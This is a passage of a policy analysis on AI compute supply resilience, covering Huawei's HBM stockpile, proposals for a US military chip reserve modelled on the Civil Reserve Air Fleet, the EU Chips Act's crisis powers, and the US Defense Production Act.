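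SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Its forecast for accelerators with HBM was much more accurate. Epoch AI's table implies 750,000 of these accelerators in 2026, slightly fewer than the year before. Of these, 240,000 are made with Chinese HBM, close to the 250,000 to 300,000 that SemiAnalysis expected. Calculating output from the scarcest part works only for a fixed design, and Huawei avoided that limit by changing the design, which made the accelerator less versatile.

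### How far Chinese factories replaced the stock

Domestically made logic dies have largely replaced foreign ones. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 to rely much more on SMIC than the 910C did. Huawei also cut each die from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. SMIC's process remains well behind TSMC's, but SMIC can make enough dies for Huawei.

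SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025, and will use about 30,000 of 350,000 by the end of 2026. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the memory dies pass their tests and 70% of the assembled stacks work, for an overall yield of about 25%. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) attributes part of the low yield to the way CXMT bonds the dies together, a process that took SK Hynix years to master. No export control covers the bonding machines, so CXMT's difficulty with bonding is mostly due to inexperience.

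CXMT also has little commercial reason to hurry into HBM. Ordinary memory gives more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and, at 2026 prices, a better margin. The company's share prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to move more of its capacity to HBM anyway, reaching 100,000 wafers a month in 2028.

CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of HBM used in many leading accelerators, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production. But Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that in late November 2026 no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping what it called its own HBM without naming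 the source. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators using Chinese HBM. Either that figure is too high or "volume" means more than the roughly one million stacks those accelerators would contain.

Prices point to a continuing shortage. Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays reporting by The Information, based on smugglers, Huawei customers and others, that by November Huawei had asked some customers to find their own memory. Huawei had also told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix chips. A Shenzhen broker said that the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about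 $4,000 in a year. The worldwide memory shortage probably explains part of the rise.

Some of this memory reaches China attached to processors too weak for data centre use. Under US rules, whether a package can be exported depends on its processor, so the memory can be shipped with it. Workshops in China then melt the solder and remove the memory stacks, many of which crack or warp in the process. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules. Nobody has published reliable figures for how much memory reaches China this way.

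Epoch AI's figures suggest that Huawei's stockpile ran out about two years before Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could replace it. Huawei's 2026 production amounts to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Using only Chinese HBM, it would not reach that level again until about 2028, when Epoch AI estimates it would produce just under a million. Until then, Huawei has to make up the shortfall with smuggling and slower memory.

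### What another stockpiler could copy

The stockpile supported about 1.2 million accelerators over roughly two years, at a modest cost. At the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes for smuggled HBM, 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks would have cost about $3.1 billion, on top of the $500 million for wafers. Almost all of Huawei's 2025 production depended on the stockpile, since CXMT was making very little HBM. Huawei still lagged its rivals, and Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

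A government that wanted a similar stockpile to last until domestic production could meet demand could estimate its size from the part's yearly use and the number of years local factories need to reach that output. If local output rises steadily from zero to full yearly use, the stockpile has to cover half of the total use over that period. Huawei's 2025 production used roughly 7 million stacks, including packaging losses. Keeping production at that level during a four-year build-up would therefore take about 14 million stockpiled stacks, compared with the 10.4 million Huawei probably had. Local factories seldom expand on schedule, and CXMT's low yields are a good reason to add a margin.

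Much of Huawei's experience does not apply to a public reserve. Huawei bought parts for its own products and began using them at once, so it never had to pay for idle stock or decide who should get it in an emergency. It also had an accelerator design and access to packaging plants. A country with neither would have to store finished accelerators, which cost more and suit fewer purposes. Even Huawei's parts suited only one generation of accelerators. Most of the stored memory was HBM2E in 16-gigabyte stacks, and the 950DT needs faster stacks of at least 24 gigabytes, so the memory left in 2026 could be used only in the older 910C.

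The dies are an especially poor example to follow, because Huawei obtained them in breach of export controls, and a supply that depends on hiding the real customer can end as soon as the manufacturer finds out. Buying memory before the deadline was more ordinary, since the December 2024 rule was the first to restrict HBM sales to China, though CSIS suggests that Huawei may have used shell companies for those purchases too. Future buyers may not get the same chance to stock up before controls take effect. Patel and colleagues urge Washington to agree timetables with its allies so that matching controls start together, which would close the gap between US and allied controls that Chinese equipment buyers have used.

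Huawei has not published its stocks, so every quantity here is an outside estimate, and some estimates differ widely. SemiAnalysis rejects a reported figure of 200,000 Ascend chips, a quarter of its own number for 2025. Most of the detailed memory figures come from SemiAnalysis, which also campaigns for tighter controls. The evidence that memory is the scarce part is much firmer than any count of memory stacks, because Huawei's prices, the design of the 950PR and Huawei's requests that customers supply their own memory also point to a shortage.

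## A chip reserve for the US military or a claim on commercial data centres

Huawei began using its stored parts almost at once, but a military that stores accelerators for a war may have to keep them for years. Carroll (2026) argues in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis* that the United States should not build such a stockpile. Maj. Katherine Carroll, a US Space Force fellow at Georgetown University, wrote the article for The Hill in April 2026. She worries that a war could force the military to retrain its AI models quickly as conditions change. Retraining can take thousands of GPUs, and the military may not have enough of them cleared for secret work.

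The military runs classified work in data centres cut off from commercial networks, typically on bases and staffed only by US citizens. It could put spare GPUs in these centres, building on programmes such as Stratus that already install GPUs in classified facilities. Alternatively, it could arrange to move classified work into commercial data centres during a defined emergency, using software to keep the data separate. Carroll prefers the commercial option, partly because of the scale of the commercial sector. She puts 2025 investment in AI hardware at about $320 billion.

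Current security rules forbid running classified work in commercial data centres, since it has to stay in dedicated sites under government control. Commercial data centres may employ foreign nationals and have weaker physical security. Carroll points out that Google Cloud already uses software to separate sensitive government data, but that data is unclassified, and a foreign intelligence service would try much harder to reach a secret military model. She accepts that software controls can fail but argues that the risk may be worth taking if it cuts retraining from weeks to days. A job that keeps 1,000 GPUs busy for four weeks would take 7,000 GPUs four days, if the work divided perfectly. Time spent moving data and approving the site would reduce that gain, so most of the preparation has to happen before the emergency.

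### How the Civil Reserve Air Fleet works

Carroll's model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which US airlines promise aircraft to the military. The military used commercial aircraft under improvised arrangements during the Berlin Airlift, and the Defense and Commerce departments set up a permanent programme in December 1951, according to The War Zone's *What The Civil Reserve Air Fleet Is And Why It’s Been Activated*. Airlines join voluntarily and get preference for the military's peacetime passenger and cargo business. In return, the military can in effect draft their aircraft and crews if too few airlines volunteer in a crisis, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

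According to the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* fact sheet, an airline in the international part of the programme must commit at least 30% of its suitable passenger aircraft and 15% of its suitable cargo aircraft, with at least four complete crews for each aircraft. Military inspectors examine the airline before it gets a contract, and officials review its safety, finances and performance every six months. The programme had 553 aircraft from 24 airlines in June 2014.

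The head of US Transportation Command can activate the Civil Reserve Air Fleet with the defense secretary's approval. Stage I covers minor regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II a major war, and Stage III national mobilisation. Airlines have 24 to 48 hours to get an aircraft ready, though the 521st Air Mobility Operations Wing's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* lists up to 72. The airlines continue to operate and maintain the aircraft while the military directs the missions.

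Other terms limit what an airline can lose. Ferrero's *Study shapes future of commercial airlift augmentation* describes a revision that reduced the mandatory Stage I commitment to one aircraft per airline. A Stage I activation lasts at least seven days, the military gives seven days' notice before ending it, and each aircraft gets at least 12 hours of use a day.

In the fleet's first 70 years, the military activated it only three times, for the Gulf War in 1990–91, the Iraq war in 2003 and the evacuation from Afghanistan in 2021. The 2021 activation took 18 aircraft from six airlines, about 3% of the 2014 fleet. A computing version of the fleet could copy most of its terms.

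| Civil Reserve Air Fleet | Possible equivalent for computing |
|---|---|
| Preference for peacetime military flights | Preference for the military's ordinary cloud contracts |
| Minimum share of suitable aircraft | Minimum share of suitable accelerators |
| At least four crews per aircraft | Enough engineers with security clearance to staff every shift |
| Inspections and six-monthly reviews | Security audits and trial runs with dummy data |
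| Stage I | The provider pauses its own research and discounted jobs |
| Stage II | The provider also pauses large training runs |
| Stage III | The provider also displaces ordinary customers, but not essential services |
| Minimum activation and notice of release | Minimum rental period and notice before it ends |
| Airline flies, military directs missions | Provider runs the machines, military controls the jobs and encryption keys |

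The law behind the programme, *Chapter 961* of the US Code's title on the armed forces, also lets the government contract with owners to build "defense features" into civilian aircraft. In a data centre, similar features could include a locked hall, a direct line to military networks and chips that support attestation. Adding them during construction would probably cost less than rebuilding a working site, and would save time in a crisis.

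Secrecy is harder to protect in a commercial data centre than on a commercial aircraft. An airline can carry a sealed crate without learning what is inside, but a chip has to decrypt data to work on it. Cloud providers also have less incentive than airlines to take part. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, according to CNAS. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for AI data centres and supercomputers in fiscal 2027, about 4% of that amount. Providers that can already sell all their capacity have little reason to accept interruptions in exchange for ordinary military contracts, so the Pentagon would probably have to pay for the right to interrupt them.

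### The computing reserve that Washington planned in 2021

The federal government has tried a similar arrangement for science. In March 2020, public laboratories, universities and companies formed a consortium that lent supercomputers to COVID-19 researchers. It had a working process for requests within a week and grew to 43 members and more than 100 projects, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). The council proposed a permanent version modelled partly on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Agencies would buy about 20% more computing than they needed, use it for ordinary work and release a much larger share of their systems in an emergency. The council estimated the cost at 20% of an agency's yearly computing investment, plus $4 million a year for an office and shared software.

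The consortium's record only partly supports Carroll's plan. Its members acted quickly because they shared a sense of urgency and could use the National Science Foundation's existing process for reviewing proposals. However, diverting the machines delayed other research. The consortium also accepted only publishable work, an arrangement the council itself considered inadequate for defence.

The permanent reserve was still not operating in August 2024, when 20 experts, mostly from government, discussed how it might respond to a gas leak and a volcanic eruption. Cohen and Patel (2024), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, name the lack of legal authority as a major obstacle and recommend settling it before a crisis. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet gets such authority from the Defense Production Act, as Air Mobility Command's *AMCI10-402* explains. NITRD,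 the federal programme that coordinates computing research, runs a pilot office for the reserve that includes the Defense Department. The office's latest listed activity is a workshop in March 2025. Congress may be more willing to extend the airline model to manufacturing than to computing. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would establish a "Civil Reserve Industrial Base".

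### The case for owning the chips

Spare GPUs already installed in a classified data centre avoid most of these difficulties. The military can use them without getting a provider's consent or displacing customers. Its staff have clearance, and its data can already be on the site. It can start work within minutes, without first arguing about whether events meet a contract's definition of an emergency. It can also rehearse on the machines it would use in a war.

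The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) supports this argument by requiring national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, degrade or secretly change an AI system on which their personnel depend. Vinh X. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, describes agencies that depend on computing and models they do not own in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A contract can penalise a provider for refusing a job, but the penalty does not supply computing to an operation that needs it that day.

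Commercial claims are also least dependable in a large war, when banks, hospitals and other agencies may want extra computing at the same time. If several of them hold claims on the same provider, it may not be able to honour them all. A buyer can't detect this risk by reading its own contract.

Even if the military owns the chips, it may still need a company's permission to use or update a model that runs on them. Agencies can meet the memorandum's requirement through contract clauses, without owning the chips. The memorandum's only "Strategic Reserve" consists of outside AI experts, but it ordered a plan within 90 days for adequate access to advanced computing, including new high-security facilities.

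The Pentagon's budget request leans towards owning chips. Its "AI Arsenal" would pay for several hardened data centres cleared for highly classified work and an initial fleet of GPUs, according to DefenseScoop. The hardware is mainly for daily use, although commanders could interrupt some of that use in an emergency. At least part of the money depends on a separate budget bill with about $350 billion for defence, and Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, reports that senior Republican appropriators were unenthusiastic about it. Lackey adds that the military buys most of its command software from operating accounts that the Iran war has depleted. Lackey's company sells such software, but any reserve of GPUs would need software to be useful.

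The Army is trying an option between a chip reserve and a claim on commercial data centres. In November 2026 it offered developers of commercial data centres land at nine bases, on condition that they also build power plants (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). Private owners would pay for the hardware. The Army could improve its access by writing leases that give it first claim on some of the computing, but a commercial data centre would not be fit for classified work just because it is on a base.

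### Idle chips in a tight market

Three activations in 70 years is about one every 23 years. If the military replaced its spare GPUs every four years, it would buy almost six generations of them between emergencies at that rate. It may need extra computing much more often than extra aircraft, since Carroll's retraining problem could arise in any sizeable conflict. Even so, GPUs held only for emergencies would be idle for most of their service life.

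Carroll also warns that government purchases would raise prices for commercial buyers. Any purchase leaves fewer chips for other buyers, but the effect on prices depends on how quickly the government buys. At G = 2.5, the world adds 150% to its existing capacity in a year, so a reserve equal to 1% of today's capacity would take about 0.7% of the year's new supply. Buying that amount evenly over the year is unlikely to move prices much, while buying it in a month would take closer to a tenth of that month's deliveries.

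Keeping the reserve at 1% of a growing total is more expensive, because the owner has to buy 1% of everything the world adds each year. Using the five companies' $700 billion as a very rough measure of yearly spending, that would be about $7 billion annually.

Ordering early could reduce the need for a stockpile. In the National Academies' *Why Experts Are Calling for a New Strategy*, an expert named Folks urges the Pentagon to work with American chip designers so that it can plan its needs and be among the first to order each new generation of chips. An early place in the order queue costs much less than a stockpile, but it doesn't help a commander who needs more computing this week, and it loses most of its value if the factories stop.

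### Oil, microcontrollers and accelerators

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in November 2025 that governments should build a "strategic national reserve of computing power", according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. OpenAI had about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments at the time, so it had an interest in governments sharing the cost.

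The obvious precedent is the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the crude oil that the United States has kept in underground salt caverns since the oil shocks of the 1970s. A barrel stored for ten years is about as useful as a new one, and the government can sell oil when prices are high and buy more when they fall. An accelerator stored for ten years would be nearly worthless for frontier work. However, a reserve of accelerators is better suited to a long disruption, because the chips can keep computing until they fail. An oil reserve that can cover a shortfall for 100 days is then empty, but accelerators would add almost as much computing on day 101 as on the first day.

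Cheap chips are closer to oil because many of them lose little value in storage. Newkirk (2025), in *An “Open Foundational” Chip Design Standard and Buyers’ Group*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a strategic microelectronics reserve that would begin with microcontrollers, power chips and other simple parts. Manufacturers make these parts with older processes, of 65 nanometres and above, and many of the parts gain nothing from smaller transistors. A shortage of microcontrollers priced at sixteen cents each was enough to stop car production.

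Simple chips are often not interchangeable. A circuit board built for an 8-pin controller cannot take one with 12 pins, even if both do the same job, so a reserve could be full of parts that fit nobody's products. Newkirk proposes a buyers' group of companies in computing, cars, communications and other critical sectors. They would agree on standard designs for parts whose details do not affect performance, and commit to using those parts in a share of their future products. The federal government would join the group, and the Commerce Department would buy standard parts for the reserve every year for about five years or more, giving manufacturers enough guaranteed demand to build factories.

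Newkirk acknowledges that the plan could fail if industries need different parts, or if subsidised Chinese factories undercut the new ones. The reserve might later add advanced memory and programmable processors, but it would not start with GPUs. It could still help keep AI computing running, since every AI server needs power and control chips. A buyers' group for accelerators would face a harder task, because the choice of chip strongly affects performance and software written for Nvidia's chips does not run on Google's without being adapted.

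### When the disruption comes and how long it lasts

As supply grows, a reserve's share of world capacity shrinks, like that of any other existing hardware. If world capacity grows by a factor of G each year, a reserve with 1% of it today will have 1% ÷ G^t after t years. If new supply stops after T years, the share stays at 1% ÷ G^T. The table uses G = 2.5 and ignores hardware failures.

| Years since purchase | Supply keeps growing | Supply stops at once | Supply stops after one year |
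|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.40% | 1% | 0.40% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 1% | 0.40% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 1% | 0.40% |

If chip supply halts, the reserve's share of computing capacity stops shrinking. It can then rise slightly, because boxed chips do not wear out as working ones do. If 9% of working accelerators failed each year, the highest rate considered earlier, a 1% reserve would equal 1.3% of the remaining capacity after three years. Technicians could also install the spares in the powered slots left by failed machines. But if supply stops only for the United States, the reserve keeps shrinking relative to the capacity of rivals whose deliveries continue.

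Nobody knows the date in advance. If a halt is equally likely on any day during the R years before the owner replaces the stock, the average share on the day it begins is:

1% × (1 − G^−R) ÷ (R × ln G)

With replacement every three years, this gives 0.34%. Yearly replacement raises it to 0.65% but requires three purchases instead of one. An owner who also runs a working fleet can do better by moving the spares into service every six months and replacing them with new ones. The reserve then never falls below 0.63%, and each accelerator loses only its first six months of use.

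Even a fresh 1% reserve equals only about four days of world growth at G = 2.5, but it would be an enormous addition for a single military. Its value depends on the kind of disruption. In a crisis lasting a few weeks, with factories still working, the military needs running machines quickly, and commercial data centres have far more of them. In a halt of several years, commercial owners can't replace what they lend and will resist lending it, so a military-owned reserve becomes more valuable. A large purchase just before such a halt would prove very useful, but one made three years earlier would have lost 94% of its relative value by the time it was needed.

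### Three ways to hold a reserve

A government can keep spare accelerators in boxes, run them daily on work it can interrupt, or pay a provider for priority access.

| Design | Cost in ordinary times | Time until usable |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed spares | Purchase, storage and testing | Hours as replacements for identical failed units; weeks or longer as added capacity |
| Hardware running interruptible work | Purchase and running costs, less the value of the work | Minutes to hours |
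| Priority contract | A yearly fee, plus rent when used | A day or two at a prepared site; much longer elsewhere |

Invented figures can illustrate how much the costs differ. Suppose an accelerator costs 60 a year to own and 20 to house and power, and ordinary customers would pay 100 a year to use it. Kept in a box, it costs 60 a year and produces nothing. If it runs interruptible work worth 70 a year, the net cost after housing and power is only 10. A provider that rents it to ordinary customers and expects to give it up for one month every five years would lose an average of 1.7 a year in rent. The provider would charge more than that, since interrupted customers may leave and an emergency may coincide with peak prices, but the fee could still be far below the cost of a boxed spare. Retired hardware would make boxed spares cheaper, but it would use more power for the same work.

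Boxed spares are the slowest way to add capacity, because staff have to install and test them first. They make most sense as replacements for broken machines during a long halt in supply. A stock equal to only a few per cent of the fleet is usually enough for that.

Running machines are better for a sudden surge because training runs can stop at a saved checkpoint, and staff can postpone simulations or the processing of old images. If the machines sit in a classified data centre, the military also keeps the control that makes ownership attractive. But users come to depend on the spare capacity. A research project that could be interrupted in its first year may have a deadline in its second, and managers will then resist stopping it.

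A priority contract can give the military access to far more hardware than it could afford to own, but only for unclassified work until the security rules change. This may still help, because moving unclassified work to commercial data centres would free some of the military's own machines for classified work. Without a contract, the government might still obtain computing through compulsory priority orders, but it would have to prepare the site during the emergency.

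For the military's most secret work, a government-owned fleet with a large share of interruptible work therefore looks better than a warehouse of GPUs or Carroll's current commercial plan. Contracts with commercial data centres are better for the overflow, and their share could grow if software separation proves secure enough for classified data. Both arrangements need practice, and the National Science and Technology Council recommended at least one exercise a year. For computing, this could be a live test in which a provider has to clear an agreed number of accelerators at short notice and run a dummy military job on them.

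## Emergency allocation laws and government chip purchases

A government that has neither a reserve nor a contract can still use the law to decide who gets the chips that remain. The United States has had such a law since 1950. The EU adopted one in 2023, in response to a shortage that had stopped car factories.

### The car chip shortage of 2021

Carmakers cancelled chip orders in spring 2020 because they expected the pandemic to depress sales for a long time. Chipmakers gave the spare capacity to makers of laptops, phones and games consoles, and when car sales recovered later that year, the carmakers had to wait behind other customers. The consultancy AlixPartners forecast in September 2021 that the chip shortage would cost carmakers $210 billion in revenue that year, because they would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles.

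Buyers then ordered more chips than they needed, which made demand look larger than it was. If a chipmaker fills 60% of every order, a customer that needs 100 chips can order 167 and hope to receive 100. If every customer does this, the chipmaker still has only 60 chips for each, so it fills 36% of each order, and customers have a reason to order even more. Some buyers also placed the same order with several suppliers and planned to cancel the extras. Chipmakers expanded partly because of these orders. By late 2022 many customers had too many chips and stopped buying, and global chip sales fell by about 8% in 2023, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association.

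Subsidies encouraged the building of more chip factories. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) warns that governments competing to attract factories could create a worldwide surplus of older types of chip.

### The crisis stage of the EU Chips Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1781* (2023), usually called the Chips Act, gives the European Commission emergency powers over chip supply, but only after a formal procedure. The procedure starts when a national authority learns of a serious risk to supply and alerts the Commission. The Commission then convenes the member states in the European Semiconductor Board, consults other countries, and asks national authorities how well prepared their main suppliers are. Member states can already discuss buying chips jointly at this stage.

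The Commission can propose a crisis stage if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that a serious disruption is causing significant shortages, and that the shortages are preventing the supply or repair of essential products badly enough to seriously harm critical sectors. These sectors include energy, transport, health, digital infrastructure and defence. The Council, made up of national ministers, then decides by qualified majority. A crisis stage lasts up to 12 months, though the Council can extend it, and all emergency measures lapse when it ends.

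Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026), a law firm's guide, points out that the act does not define terms such as "serious disruptions" and "significant shortages", which gives the Commission broad discretion to interpret them. The guide argues that a severe disruption at the leading maker of advanced chips could meet both conditions.

During a crisis stage, the Commission has three powers.

| Power | Who has to comply | Maximum penalty |
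|---|---|---|
| Information request | Any company in the chip supply chain | €300,000, or €50,000 for smaller companies |
| Priority-rated order | Plants with a special status under the act, and companies that accepted the duty in return for public money | 1.5% of daily turnover for each working day, or 0.5% for smaller companies |
| Common purchasing | Nobody; member states choose whether to join | None |

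Priority-rated orders are a last resort. The Commission must first hear the company's view on whether the order is feasible. It then sets the deadline and, where relevant, the product and quantity. The price must be fair and reasonable. The order overrides the company's other contracts, and customers whose deliveries are late as a result cannot claim damages from the company. The chips can go only to critical sectors and their suppliers, and only if they could not avoid the shortage despite taking sensible precautions. The Commission can ask them for evidence, which should discourage inflated orders and relying on the state instead of keeping stock.

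Common purchasing requires at least two member states to ask the Commission to buy on their behalf. Buying together stops them from bidding against each other, and Freshfields compares it to the EU's joint purchase of COVID-19 vaccines. The Commission can also help pay for production in return for first claim on the output.

The penalties are small enough that a company might prefer to pay them. A year has about 250 working days, so a company that refused an order for a whole year would owe at most 3.75 days' turnover, or about 1% of its annual sales. If the order covered 5% of its output and other customers would pay 50% more for those chips, refusing would earn it an extra 2.5% of annual sales. Refusing would also anger the governments that had helped pay for its plant, which may deter it more than the penalties.

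### The Nexperia dispute

The Council appears never to have activated the crisis stage. *The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026), a review of the law's first three years for the European Parliament's research service, mentions no activation. It cites a 2025 finding by the European Court of Auditors that the crisis mechanisms were "not yet ready for deployment". At the time of the audit, six companies were still awaiting approvals connected with priority-rated orders. The Commission gave four projects the special status in October 2025.

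A real disruption came in the same month, involving Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands that makes simple, older types of chip. According to Bruegel's *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy*, Nexperia had begun to transfer production know-how from the Netherlands that summer. The Dutch government intervened under the national Goods Availability Act. China then blocked exports of Nexperia chips, and carmakers in several EU countries ran short.

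The episode exposed a circular problem in the Chips Act. The Commission needs reliable evidence to propose a crisis stage, but it can't compel companies to provide any until the stage has begun. For an earlier risk assessment, the Commission and member states had tried a voluntary survey of companies' chip use, stocks and suppliers, but the answers contained too little information to identify the critical dependencies.

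A priority-rated order would probably not have solved the shortage either. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Europe but packages most of its chips in China, so its European plants could have made more wafers without increasing the supply of finished chips. The Martens Centre's *Strategic Autonomy Requires a Strategic Partner* (2026) traces the crisis to decades of buying based on cost and giving too little weight to geopolitical risk.

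### The proposed Chips Act 2.0

On 3 June 2026, the Commission proposed a law to replace the Chips Act. According to Freshfields, the definition of a crisis and the Council's role would stay the same, but companies would have to answer information requests as soon as there is an alert or face fines of up to €300,000. That would largely fix the circular problem. Priority-rated orders could also extend to makers of equipment and materials, packaging plants and some chip designers.

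The other main addition is an industry-run data platform that would model the supply chain, issue warnings and run stress tests. Production plants with a special status would have to take part. Other companies could join voluntarily, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives them an incentive by exempting participants from answering individual information requests. The Commission also plans to publish a crisis manual by the second quarter of 2027, drawing on a first simulation exercise held with member states in 2025.

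The revision does not add any chip stockpiles. The ten policy measures in its impact assessment include research funding, faster permits, skills programmes and the data platform. The closest to a stockpile is a recommendation that public buyers ask bidders where their chips come from and whether they have a second source. The assessment counts larger inventories among the costs of uncertain supply, because they make European manufacturers less competitive. That is true in a normal year, but a manufacturer with three months of chips in stock could have kept working through the first months of the Nexperia dispute.

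The proposal was still at first reading in November 2026, according to BILL's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), an automated legislative tracker. The EU institutions aim to adopt it by the second quarter of 2027, and the 2023 law applies until a new one takes effect. *Chips Act 2 From Crisis to Strategic Vision*, a paper by the trade association Orgalim, calls the 2023 law's processes, including the crisis mechanism, too complex and too slow.

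### The US Defense Production Act

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the US president can require companies to put contracts that promote the national defence ahead of all others, even when no shortage has been declared. The Pentagon uses this power routinely. The act defines "national defense" broadly, to include protecting critical infrastructure, and the government used the same power during the baby formula shortage of 2022. But before controlling how a scarce material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is essential to national defence and that the government could not otherwise get enough of it without causing appreciable hardship.

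Title III lets the president buy industrial goods, or promise to buy them, for government use or resale. Unlike a priority order, this power could be used to build up a stock. Purchases above $50 million need approval from Congress, but the president can waive this rule in a national emergency or to prevent a severe shortfall.

*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposed that the government buy GPUs under Title III of the act, use Title I to get them ahead of other customers, and run them as a public cloud for research and other public purposes. The money would come from the act's fund, which received $588 million in fiscal 2024. At about $30,000 each, a typical price at the time, that would have bought roughly 19,600 H100s, somewhat more than Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. This estimate excludes the cost of servers, buildings and electricity.

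Dodge's main aims are competition, security and public research, but the plan would also help with continuity, since a government that owned a working cloud could interrupt routine jobs in an emergency. However, taking chips during a shortage leaves other buyers without them. Dodge cites a warning, collected by Congress's audit office, that a defence order might deprive a manufacturer of lifesaving medical equipment. The proposal describes the law as it stood in 2024, and Congress has to renew most of the act's powers periodically.

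For AI, the American law is much more useful than the European one because of the companies it covers. Nvidia is an American company, so a priority order could redirect accelerators made for it in Taiwan. The law also covers TSMC's plants in Arizona. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) puts TSMC's planned US expansion at $165 billion. Title I covers services and facilities as well as goods, so the government could in principle require a cloud company to serve a hospital before other customers. The EU's crisis powers cover chips, the materials for making them and half-finished products, but not computing time.

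### Britain's "strategic purchases"

In June 2026, the British government said it would buy AI chips from British companies. *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that Technology Secretary Liz Kendall would announce "strategic purchases" at London Tech Week, along with access to public funding and investment in skills. The report gives no budget, quantity or delivery date for the purchases. Its firmest figure is £100 million already committed to a separate research programme, half of it for a laboratory where start-ups can test their hardware.

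The aim is to support domestic firms. Britain had recently lost two chip designers to foreign buyers, Graphcore to Japan's SoftBank and Alphawave to Qualcomm of the United States. The government wants British firms to win 5% of the world chip market, worth about £37 billion. Nothing in the report suggests that the government would hold any of the chips for an emergency.

The purchases could still help continuity slightly by adding to the hardware in Britain and sustaining an alternative to Nvidia's designs. They would do little to offset a halt in Taiwanese chip production if the British designs depend on the same factories, as Graphcore's did. The EU has a similar plan for its public AI computing centres to test and buy chips designed in Europe. The latest round of US chip funding, $874 million for seven companies, also goes to developing new technology, such as optical links and ways of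 stacking chips. These programmes may strengthen supply in several years, but none would provide spare accelerators in the short term.

### What government policies mention

Governments write far more about subsidies and data than about most of the physical supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) draws on a review of 117 policy documents by the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge. The review divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity. Public investment, standards bodies, rules on where data is held, and specialised or national datasets account for about a third of all references. Roughly 46 of the 137 elements are never mentioned.

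The review's results do not show how often governments mention spares, reserves or replacement. The review sorts policies into six types: funding, restricting, monitoring, aspiring, requiring and facilitating. A purchase of spare accelerators would count as funding, as would a subsidy for a new factory. The results fit the idea that governments neglect continuity, but they are weak evidence for it.

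The report's distinction between where a company is headquartered and where it produces is more useful here. Swiss companies supply nine elements of the chain, but only one is produced in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, but four are produced in Vietnam, including chip packaging and testing. A Swiss allocation law that applied only to domestic plants would therefore cover very little production. A similar law in Vietnam would mostly affect foreign companies, which might respond by building their next plant elsewhere.

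### What a priority order can protect

Emergency orders work only if factories in a government's jurisdiction can make the chips it needs. The EU has about 8% of the world's capacity for making wafers into chips, and its only leading-edge plant is Intel's in Ireland, which makes Intel's own processors. TSMC and its partners are building a plant in Dresden that will start production in late 2027, but its finest process will be 12 nanometres, whereas current accelerators use three to five. The Commission hopes for pilot production of leading-edge chips at a new European plant between 2030 and 2033. Until then, an order for AI accelerators would probably be both useless and unlawful, because the Chips Act forbids the Commission from issuing orders that a plant cannot fill. The EU therefore depends on agreements with its suppliers, such as the US-led Pax Silica partnership, which it has signed.

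Supporters of allocation laws can reply that the laws are meant to protect essential users from being outbid, which doesn't require any extra chips. Suppose customers need 100 chips, factories can supply 70, and hospitals, power grids and the armed forces need 10 of the 100. An equal cut would give everyone 70% of what they need, while giving the essential users all 10 of theirs would still leave everyone else with 67%. In an open market, the essential users could get much less than 70%, since a hospital can't pay as much as an AI company.

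Emergency allocation works only while few users have priority. If priority users accounted for half of demand, the rest would get 40% of what they need, and every industry would lobby to join the priority list. The EU's list already includes "digital infrastructure", so a large cloud company could argue that its AI data centres qualify.

The reply is most convincing for the chips that Europe makes. European companies are strong in microcontrollers, sensors and power electronics, which hospitals and grids need in large numbers and AI data centres also buy. An order to deliver these first could keep a ventilator factory or a substation supplier working through a shortage, and could secure the power and control parts needed to repair an AI server. However, new chips take months to make, even with priority, so a hospital that needs a part within days depends on someone already having it in stock.

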